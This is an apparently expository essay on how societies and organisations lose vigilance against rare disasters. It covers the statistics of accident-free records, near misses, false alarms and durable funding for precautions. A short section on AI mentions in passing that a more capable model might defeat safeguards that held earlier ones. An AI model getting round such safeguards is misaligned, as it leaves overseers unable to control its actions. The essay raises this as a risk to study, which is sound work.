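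Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, describes a "drift into failure" in which organisations under competitive pressure make a series of small changes, each of which makes the next easier to justify.

A made-up example shows why the first cuts to a safety margin seem harmless. Suppose the greatest strain on a system each year follows a bell curve, and the system can at first survive a strain four standard deviations above average. After every year without an accident, managers cut that margin by half a standard deviation.

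| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, in standard deviations | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Chance of an accident that year | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

By the fifth year the risk of an accident is about 700 times what it was in the first. Yet more than 99% of organisations that made these cuts would have had no accident in the first four years, and their managers would have taken that record as apparent proof that the margin had been too large.

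A NASA article (2013) compares a similar pattern to a pendulum. Success encourages engineers to trim safety margins to save money and produce more elegant designs, until a failure brings attention back to safety.

Sedlar and colleagues (2023) reviewed 33 studies of the normalization of deviance outside spaceflight, in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to Barkett and colleagues, the review found consistent evidence of it in all five industries. The concept is clearly useful in many settings, but a review of studies that apply it can't show how often normalized deviance leads to disaster.

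### How often does drift end harmlessly?

Investigators usually look for drift after something has gone wrong, when they know which warning mattered and can trace it back through years of paperwork. They don't do the same for the thousands of odd readings and small departures from procedure that never led to anything. In the made-up example, about 97% of the organisations would have got through all five years, and few people would have studied them.

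Case studies of accidents can show how often disasters followed drift, in which people came to accept warning signs, but not how common drift is in similar organisations that had no disaster. Suppose that nine in ten disasters followed drift. If nine in ten similar organisations without a disaster had also drifted, an inspector who found drift would learn nothing about which organisation was in danger. If only one in ten had, finding drift would multiply the odds of a disaster by nine. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works, "not how often they end in failure".

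The shuttle shows how serious this objection is. Every mission came back with anomalies on many parts, and two of those problems each destroyed a shuttle. If NASA had grounded the fleet for every anomaly, it might never have flown. But Ray and Boisjoly described the danger to Challenger in writing before the accident, so it wasn't recognised only in hindsight. We can't tell from the record how many equally worried memos turned out to be wrong.

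Vaughan later studied American air traffic controllers, who also had tight budgets, old equipment and too few staff, but avoided catastrophe. They often departed from standard procedures because national rules didn't suit every local airspace, and Vaughan thinks this improvisation helped keep the system safe. Controllers could also argue openly with one another and with managers, and since the 1990s they have had a legal right to help design new technology. This suggests that departing from a standard is not dangerous in itself. Whether the people who see a problem can get others to act on it may matter more, but comparing two organisations chosen for their different outcomes can't establish this.

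In a better test, researchers would record departures from safety standards at the time managers accept them, across many organisations, and follow every case for years. They could then compare how often accidents happened in these cases and in cases where managers insisted on the original standard. They could also remove the outcomes from the records of organisations that did and didn't have accidents, and see whether experts could tell the two groups apart.

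After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an engineering centre to build a database of anomalies going back to the start of the shuttle programme and to check whether engineers had been right to dismiss them. A record that includes the cases where they were right could help show how often drift ends harmlessly.

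## What does a long run without an accident show?

Thirty years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 20%, but weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1% or 2%. How far a society can reasonably relax after such a run depends on what it had reason to believe about the risk at the start and whether the risk has since changed.

### The rule of three

With a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance of $n$ quiet years in a row is $(1-h)^n$, as before. Setting this to 5% gives the highest risk that a quiet record doesn't strongly contradict:

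$$(1-h)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 years without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual risk is about 10% by the $3/n$ approximation and 9.5% by exact calculation. If the true annual risk were above 9.5%, fewer than one society in 20 would get through 30 years without an accident.

The formula, known as the rule of three, gives an upper 95% bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. By the same reasoning, the space shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger were compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

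The bound is a pessimistic limit, so it is a poor best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism grows when people combine several bounds. Suppose ten independent dangers have each gone 30 years without an accident. Each has a bound of 9.5%, and combining these bounds gives a 63% chance that at least one causes an accident next year. But the ten as a group have also gone 30 years without an accident, so the bound for the group is also 9.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything one knows about a danger instead, arguing that it is better to be "candid than conservative".

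### Laplace's rule

Under a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century, the estimated chance that an event happens next year, after $n$ years without it, is $1/(n+2)$.

| Quiet years | Upper 95% bound on the yearly risk | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The rule assumes that each year is an independent trial with the same unknown risk, and that every risk between 0% and 100% was equally likely at the start. The second assumption is hard to believe for most catastrophes, since it implies a 50% chance of one in the first year. Applying the rule to months instead of years raises that to 92%. After 30 quiet years, the choice between years and months hardly matters (3.1% against 3.2% for the next year), but after only two or three, the estimate depends heavily on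 the starting assumption.

### How much relaxation is justified?

Laplace's rule gives no weight to the possibility that there is no danger at all, which is often what people disagree about. Suppose someone starts at even odds between "no danger" and "a danger of 2% a year". If there is no danger, 30 quiet years are certain. If the danger is real, their chance is $0.98^{30}$, or about 0.545. Bayes's theorem then gives

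$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{30 quiet years}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.545}{0.5 \times 0.545 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.35$$

Thirty years without an accident should lower this person's belief in the danger from 50% to 35%. Lowering it below 5% would take 146 such years.

The person's overall estimate of the yearly risk falls from 1% to about 0.7%. If precautions should be proportional to risk, that drop justifies cutting them by about 30%, and a cut of 90% would be complacent. Vigilance that halves every five years, roughly as homeowners' extra flood insurance does, would have fallen by 98%. Proportionality is only a rough guide, though, because some precautions stop working if they are cut by a third.

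The result also depends heavily on the size of the suspected danger. The table gives the probability that a danger is real after a run without an accident, given a starting probability of 50% in every case.

| Suspected yearly risk | After 10 quiet years | After 30 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.7% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 2% | 45.0% | 35.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |

Thirty years without an accident almost rule out a yearly risk of 20%. But even a century without one is almost no evidence against a yearly risk of 0.2%, because at that rate the chance of an accident within 100 years is only 18%.

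### When the danger grows

All these formulas assume that the risk stays constant. Suppose instead it is 0.1% a year for the first five years and then doubles every five years. The chance of 30 years without a catastrophe is about 73%, so most people in this position would see none. But the risk then rises to 6.4% a year, and to 12.8% five years later, which makes the chance of a catastrophe in the following decade 64%. Laplace's rule would put it at 24%.

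Statistical analysis of an accident-free record can't show whether the danger is steady or growing, because either can produce the same record. People need separate evidence about what drives the danger, such as how many laboratories handle dangerous viruses or what a new technology can do. This evidence can also justify relaxing sooner. If engineers have removed a known cause of accidents, the risk may be much lower than the length of the record alone suggests.

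### When precautions kept things quiet

A long run without an accident reflects both the danger and the precautions against it. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that there is no danger or that there is a 4% chance of an accident each year, which existing precautions reduce to 0.2%. After 30 years without an accident, the probability that the danger exists is still about 48%, because a well-controlled danger produces almost the same record as no danger. The overall risk of an accident is then about 0.1% a year with the precautions in place, but would be about 1.9%, or 20 times as high, without them.

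This is a numerical example of the preparedness paradox. Years without an accident are some evidence that the precautions are sufficient, but hardly any evidence that they are unnecessary. Better evidence of whether they are necessary comes from places that dropped them, as with malaria, or from working out how each one prevents harm.

### When only survivors can look back

Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates of such risks based on Earth's history will be too low, because observers can only live on a planet where no such event has wiped out their ancestors. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the record that observers could never see.

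Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in some period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Among the histories in which people exist afterwards, the share that contain an eruption is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the historical record suggests. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly cause extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival creates a "false sense of security". They used the ages of planets instead and estimated that natural catastrophes that destroy a planet happen at most once in a billion years.

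The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this reasoning leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose humanity has lived through 11 periods and finds one eruption in the record. Given that people survived, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance per period is one half as it is if the chance is one in 11, which is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is one in 11. Together, these favour the lower figure by about 72 to 1, exactly as one head in 11 tosses of a biased coin would.

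Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. No eruption on Earth could have prevented the Martian from existing, so there is no shadow. But the Martian has essentially the same evidence about volcanoes as we do and should draw the same conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that the argument depends on contested views about how to reason from one's own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also tentatively rejects the effect.

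Thomas's argument seems stronger, because the 5.5-fold correction doesn't account for how unlikely survival would have been if eruptions were that common. The two views differ enormously over billions of years, but much less over a few decades. If the 2% danger in the earlier example were a danger of extinction, 30 quiet years would leave the probability that the danger is that high at 50% on the strictest reading of the anthropic shadow, and lower it to 35% on Thomas's view. The shadow barely affects estimates for catastrophes that most people would survive. Ćirković and colleagues were also writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and they note that deep history rarely provides much evidence about dangers that humans create.

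### What engineers can prove by testing

Safety engineers face the same problem whenever a system must almost never fail. The usual requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing would show that software is that reliable. If the tester begins with no idea of the failure rate, and the software runs for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it lasts another $t$ hours is

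$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run without an accident has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without one. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years to accumulate those hours.

A tester with good reasons to trust the software can start from a stronger belief, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a tester who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

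Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a long clean record from before the repair doesn't fully apply to the repaired system.

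Combining test results with a maker's good track record helps only moderately. One practical answer is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice means adding separate safety mechanisms.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held two decades later. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation and the checks on its results could be trusted. They also denied ever setting one fixed limit on what testing can prove, and said the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

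Driverless cars show how the difficulty varies with the kind of accident. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as American human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
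| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for that and about 500 years for the 11 billion miles. (The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the difference.)

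Since then, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven far more miles than a test fleet could. It reported that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271 million driverless miles (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

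These figures are strong evidence about common crashes. Drawing conclusions about deaths is harder. Waymo's mileage nearly equals the 275 million miles in the table, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but that is an inference about how crashes work, and mileage alone can't confirm it yet. The software also changes over time, so part of the record comes from older versions.

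### What a quiet record would mean for AI

Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to a development method that had always worked before. If a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) had released five generations of models without a catastrophe, the same rule would put the chance of a catastrophe from the sixth at one in seven. That number comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows how little five successes can establish. The rule also assumes that the sixth generation resembles the first five. AI models change much more between generations than an airliner's software does, and engineers have no good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

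An accident-free record with earlier AI models may be weak evidence that a more capable one is safe, because the added capability is what worries people. If models can cause a catastrophe only above some level of ability, optimists and pessimists would both expect no catastrophe below that level, so its absence gives neither much reason to change their mind. Millions of users can test a model for more hours than any aircraft test lasts. This is a good way to find common faults, but ordinary use may never include the rare situation in which a serious fault appears.

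Part of a developer's record applies to its next model, because the developer often keeps the same staff, tests and safeguards. If its tests have repeatedly predicted how new models would behave, that is some evidence that they will do so again. The record is weaker evidence if the next model might be able to defeat a safeguard that held the last one.

Makers of conventional machines build trust by changing little in each new design and running it long enough to establish its own record. AI developers could make their records more informative in the same way, by making smaller jumps in ability and leaving more time between them. Littlewood and Strigini caution that this works less well for software, where even a small change can introduce a serious fault.

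## Do near misses and false alarms sharpen vigilance or dull it?

Near misses often make people less careful, because an escape feels like a success. Near misses tend to renew vigilance only when people can see how close the harm came. The evidence on false alarms is more mixed. One large study of tornadoes suggests that frequent false alarms lead to more deaths, but other studies find little or no effect.

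### Judging by the outcome

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that the flaw caused trouble but the spacecraft survived by luck, and some that the flaw ended the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but gave the manager whose mission failed lower ratings.

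In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier of two options. They felt safer, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that the feeling comes from associations and the estimate from deliberate reasoning. If so, repeating the statistics may not make people more careful.

The effect also appears with natural hazards. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who knew of a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk and disasters. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Near misses strongly affected their decisions even when the researchers varied the stated probability of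 damage.

Feeling safer after a near miss isn't always a mistake. A near miss shows that something can go wrong, but also that the system can survive it, and these facts push the estimated risk in opposite directions. Suppose a part has failed in one of 100 tests, and one of two simulated failures destroyed the vehicle. On the next flight the part fails and the vehicle survives. Adding the flight to the earlier results gives:

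| | Before the flight | After the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the part fails | 1 in 100 | 2 in 101 |
| Chance that a failure destroys the vehicle | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance of losing the vehicle on a flight | 0.50% | 0.66% |

The estimated risk has risen by about a third. An engineer who noticed only that the vehicle survived would instead have cut the estimate by a third, to 0.33%. When a hazard is familiar, such as a yearly storm season, people already expect storms, so a homeowner whose house withstands one has some reason to feel safer, but much less if the storm happened to turn away.

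### Near misses that look like resilience or vulnerability

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they describe it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" near misses and the second kind "vulnerable" near misses, after the quality people see in the system.

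People are more likely to see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability when it causes visible damage. In an experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who learned of a harmless near miss took less protective action than people who knew of no near miss or knew of one with obvious harm. They were more optimistic, but no more willing to take risks in general. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, which drew on 298 respondents, found that some people are by disposition more likely than others to see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability.

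These experiments mostly involve imagined dangers, and people may react differently to real ones. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire but also planned more precautions, across nine kinds. These reactions are compatible because the fire may have burned some of the nearby fuel while also showing people what they should have done to protect their homes. The study measured what residents intended to do, though, and they may not have followed through.

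### What organisations learn and forget

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and concluded that these organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. If the same is true of other organisations, one that rarely fails would learn less and forget what it learned sooner.

The method behind this result can make organisations appear to learn from failure when they haven't. Researchers often test whether an organisation's chance of failure depends on its running totals of past successes and failures. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) applied this test to 1,000 randomly generated attempts, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. In their example, each past failure still seemed to reduce the chance of another by about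 three percentage points.

This happens because each stretch of successes ends in a failure. During the stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes climbs, so a long run of success seems to make failure more likely. The next stretch starts with one more past failure and a new run of successes, which looks like learning from failure. Another statistical problem makes such patterns seem significant in nearly half of random data sets, instead of the expected 5%.

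Bennett and Snyder then used a different method to test whether a failed liver transplant improved the results of the next few, and found no direct evidence that it did. They did not re-run the rocket study, so its conclusion may still be right, but it is much less secure than it first appears.

The best-known measurements of how fast organisations forget concern production, not safety. Linda Argote and colleagues estimated in 1990 that American shipyards in the Second World War kept 75% of their production know-how from one month to the next, which would leave about 3% after a year. Peter Thompson later reanalysed the shipyards and estimated a loss of roughly 4–6% a month, which would leave about half or a little more after a year. Estimates that differ this much for the same industry are a poor basis for predicting how long a safety lesson will last.

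A study of drug companies gives more direct evidence on safety. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) argues that firms swing between safety and other goals. It covered 146 companies between 1997 and 2004, 48 of which had a serious drug error, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Such an error could lead to the withdrawal of a drug, a refusal of approval or a new boxed warning on the label. After an error, firms applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, but this caution declined over time.

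The researchers blame staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives and pressure from investors, as well as complacency after a period without errors. The preparedness paradox can also occur inside a company. In *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro told Becker's Hospital Review that early success in preventing a repeat can create a false sense of security.

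However, the study shows a swing in activity more clearly than a swing in vigilance, because patents and trials measure attention only indirectly. A firm may run more trials because a regulator demands them, and apply for fewer patents because it has lost money. It may later end the extra trials because they have answered the safety question, not because it has forgotten the problem.

In the computer simulation in Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, firms that put safety first made fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation added no new data, but it describes a real difficulty for any organisation that hopes to learn mainly from its own accidents.

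### Do people stop listening to false alarms?

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore warnings after earlier ones were false alarms. The strongest evidence for it comes from the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared casualties in areas where different shares of tornado warnings had been false alarms, controlling for other factors. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more.

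Hurricane evacuations seem to be different. In July 1996, many people in South Carolina left their homes before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached less than two months later. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a cry-wolf effect in how people responded to Fran and found none. As Dillon describes the study, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

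Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the American Southeast and found in 2019 that a county's false alarm record made no difference. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but these residents believed the warnings were more accurate than that.

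The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which matter most, but they couldn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways their adjustments missed, such as having more dangerous tornadoes or weaker houses. Surveys ask about behaviour directly, but people may misremember what they did or say what they think they should have done. Both surveys also found that residents' beliefs about false alarms didn't match the local record, so it is unclear how that record would change their behaviour.

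The kind of warning probably matters as well. People can watch a hurricane for days and see it devastate the next state, so they know the danger was real. A tornado warning gives them minutes, and if nothing happens they may never learn why. Tornado warnings are also much more frequent in some places, so people have more chances to tire of them.

A sensible warning system for rare disasters will produce many false alarms. If a warning has probability $p$ of coming true, and acting on it costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$ when it does, then acting is worthwhile when

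$$pL > C$$

If a warning has a 25% chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile when the loss prevented is more than four times the cost of acting. If the chance is 1%, the loss has to be more than 100 times the cost, which is still plausible for a cheap precaution against a catastrophe. But people who correctly act on such warnings will find that 99 out of 100 are false alarms.

Including probabilities in warnings may help people respond to them better. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. A slight reduction in false alarms made little difference to how often they followed advice, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both their compliance and their decisions.

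### False alarm or disaster averted?

When little goes wrong after a large precaution, people can argue for decades about whether the precaution prevented a disaster or the alarm was false, as with the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Very little went wrong, after American governments and businesses had spent about $100 billion on the problem by the US Commerce Department's estimate.

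Critics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point out that little went wrong in places that had done much less to prepare for the Y2K bug. Italy and South Korea had few problems, as did many American schools and small businesses that had barely prepared. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. However, latecomers could use software that others had already paid to fix, and many relied less on computers. The bug could also do harm where nobody had fixed it. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Repairs at banks and power companies were probably worthwhile, but many smaller organisations could have waited and fixed what broke.

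The American flu campaign of 1976 is easier to judge, because its timing shows that it did not avert a disaster. Early that year, a swine flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The government stopped it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

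The virus had stopped spreading in February, eight months before the first vaccinations. The campaign therefore can't have prevented a pandemic, although nobody could be sure in March that the virus had gone. In their review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (1978) criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine when they decided to make it, without saying what evidence would change their minds. Stockpiling the vaccine first would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.

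The 2009 H1N1 pandemic was real but milder than governments had prepared for. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues later estimated that it killed about 284,500 people worldwide in its first year. In the United States it killed about 12,500, and CDC researchers estimated that vaccination prevented another 200 to 500 deaths. The relatively low death toll was mostly luck. Vaccination reduced American deaths by at most about 4%, partly because most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn peak.

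Many people nevertheless remembered 2009 as an overreaction. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than six million people, and critics ridiculed the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for the waste. The state's mask reserve fell from about 1.7 billion in 2009 to 117 million surgical masks in March 2020, with none of the more protective kind. Embarrassment over 2009 probably contributed to the decline, but so did tight budgets and a policy that made employers responsible for their own supplies.

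### When a small event renews vigilance

In a near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at higher power could be disastrous. The company still hadn't sent operators at other plants the new instructions he wanted when much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

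In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining was still containing the pressure. The regulator had let the plant postpone the inspection by several weeks. After the discovery, the plant stayed shut for two years, and the regulator ordered inspections of the lids at every American reactor of the same general type.

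Somebody understood the cause in both cases, so a clear cause isn't enough to prompt action, though it helps because people know what to inspect. In 2002 a photograph of the hole also made the vulnerability obvious, whereas in 1977 the reactor was undamaged and the incident could be seen as a success. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar difference in American airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those in which it wasn't. The same problem may limit what people learn from AI warning shots, since a developer that stops an incident in time can present it as proof that its safeguards work.

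The regulator in 2002 also had the legal power to demand answers from every plant, while Dunn could only write memos. A duty to investigate matters most for near misses that look harmless, because few people will examine those by choice. Such a duty also lets investigators find out whether skill or luck prevented the disaster before everyone involved has concluded that it was skill.

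## How can funding and legal duties outlast public interest?

A precaution depends less on public interest if it continues until someone deliberately ends it. If a parliament must approve the funding every year, supporters have to win every vote. If each vote carries a 3% chance of ending a programme, the chance that it survives 30 yearly votes is $0.97^{30}$, or about 40%. With the same risk per vote but a vote only every six years, its chance of surviving those 30 years is 86%. But if opponents save their efforts for the rarer votes and raise the risk per vote to 17%, the programme is no safer than before.

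The Netherlands, Finland and the United States have all tried to commit money or legal duties in advance, with very different results.

### Dutch flood protection

Water boards have looked after Dutch dikes since the 13th century. They hold their own elections and tax households, landowners and businesses. They can't spend the money on schools or roads, and the national parliament doesn't vote on it each year.

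The taxes raised by Dutch water boards did not prevent the flood of 1 February 1953, when a storm surge broke through the dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. There were about 2,600 boards at the time, many of them too small to afford more than upkeep. Engineers usually set the height of a dike by the highest water on record plus a margin, so the dikes were designed for past floods. After a flood in 1916, the government had dammed the Zuiderzee, a large inlet further north, but it did much less for the south-west. By the late 1930s Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water authority, had found that many dikes there were too low. The authorities did not publicise this, and war and reconstruction then took priority.

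Dedicated income had paid for maintaining the dikes for seven centuries, but nobody had a legal duty to bring them up to a given level of safety. Within three weeks of the flood, the government appointed a Delta Commission, which based its standards on probability instead of the last disaster. Along the coast of Holland, the defences had to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958, and the last of the great barriers opened in 1997.

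A 1996 Dutch law set standards for all the main flood defences and required regular inspections. In 2011 inspectors found that about a third of the defences did not meet the standards, although no flood had drawn attention to them. A dike that fails its inspection joins a national strengthening programme, and the government and the water boards each pay about half the cost. Since 2017 the law has aimed to limit the yearly risk of death by flooding to 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind the dikes by 2050. Dike managers must assess their defences at least every 12 years.

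According to the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, the national share comes from the Delta Fund, which has had a legal basis in the Water Act since January 2012. The act also sets out the role of the Delta Commissioner, whose proposals the minister must send to parliament every year. The programme's partners review its whole strategy every six years.

These arrangements seem to work without much public interest. The inspections and repairs were still going on in 2014, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that Dutch people knew little about their flood risk and took their protection for granted.

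The funding is less secure than the legal duty. Parliament still passes a budget for the Delta Fund each year, and it did not approve the 2026 budget until that April. The government has also withheld the fund's inflation adjustment, according to a budget document on the state's official gazette site, Officiële bekendmakingen. American preparedness grants lost much of their value in the same way. An earlier estimate in the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* put the money available until 2050 at €27.4 billion and the need at €30.8 billion. The programme now expects to have €29 billion and need €38 billion, so the gap has grown from €3.4 billion to €9 billion.

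In September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, called for the Netherlands to at least double its total water spending, which was about 1% of national income, or just over €11 billion a year. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that this would include preparing to replace the storm barrier near Rotterdam. Verdaas made the appeal in a scheduled review, after a severe drought but without a flood. His job is to ask for water funding, so he has a reason to ask for a lot. Still, the legal standard lets parliament see, before a dike breaks, how much work remains, which it could hardly do in 1953.

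### Finland and Sweden

Finland set up its National Emergency Supply Agency in 1993, during a deep recession and just after the Soviet Union collapsed. A dedicated fund pays for reserves of fuel, grain, medicines and other essentials, and for backup systems. Its income comes from a fee on energy, about 0.5% of the retail price according to the agency's *Finances*. Parliament could abolish the fee, but that would save each household very little and would not directly free money for other ministries.

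Finland's fund lasted through three decades in which most of Europe felt safe. The fee once raised €42.5 million a year, and the agency's balance sheet had reached €2.3 billion by 2022. In 2020 Finland could open a large stockpile of medical supplies when many countries had little in reserve. But a dedicated fund does not guarantee good management. In April 2020 the agency's head resigned after the agency bought masks that were unfit for hospitals.

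Sweden also kept large stocks of food, fuel and medical supplies during the Cold War as part of its "total defence", a plan for the whole society to keep functioning in a war. In the 1990s and early 2000s, governments sold or scrapped most of the stocks. They assumed there would be years of warning before any attack, and after Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, they relied on the EU's common market for food. The government resumed total defence planning in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea.

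Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and lost territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, while Sweden has no border with Russia and has not fought a war since 1814. Finland also kept conscription and a large wartime army throughout this period, which its supply fund can't explain. The same worry about Russia probably lay behind the fund, conscription and the army. Most Finnish trade also goes through the Baltic Sea, so a blockade there would hurt Finland whoever imposed it.

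But sharing about 200 kilometres of border with Russia was not enough to make Norway keep its emergency grain stores, which it had closed by 2003 and is now rebuilding. The comparison is imperfect because Norway had been in NATO since 1949 and could expect help from allies. Geography and history are probably the main reasons Finns wanted to stay prepared. The fund helps explain how they kept paying when the danger seemed small, but the three countries differ in too many ways for us to measure the fund's effect.

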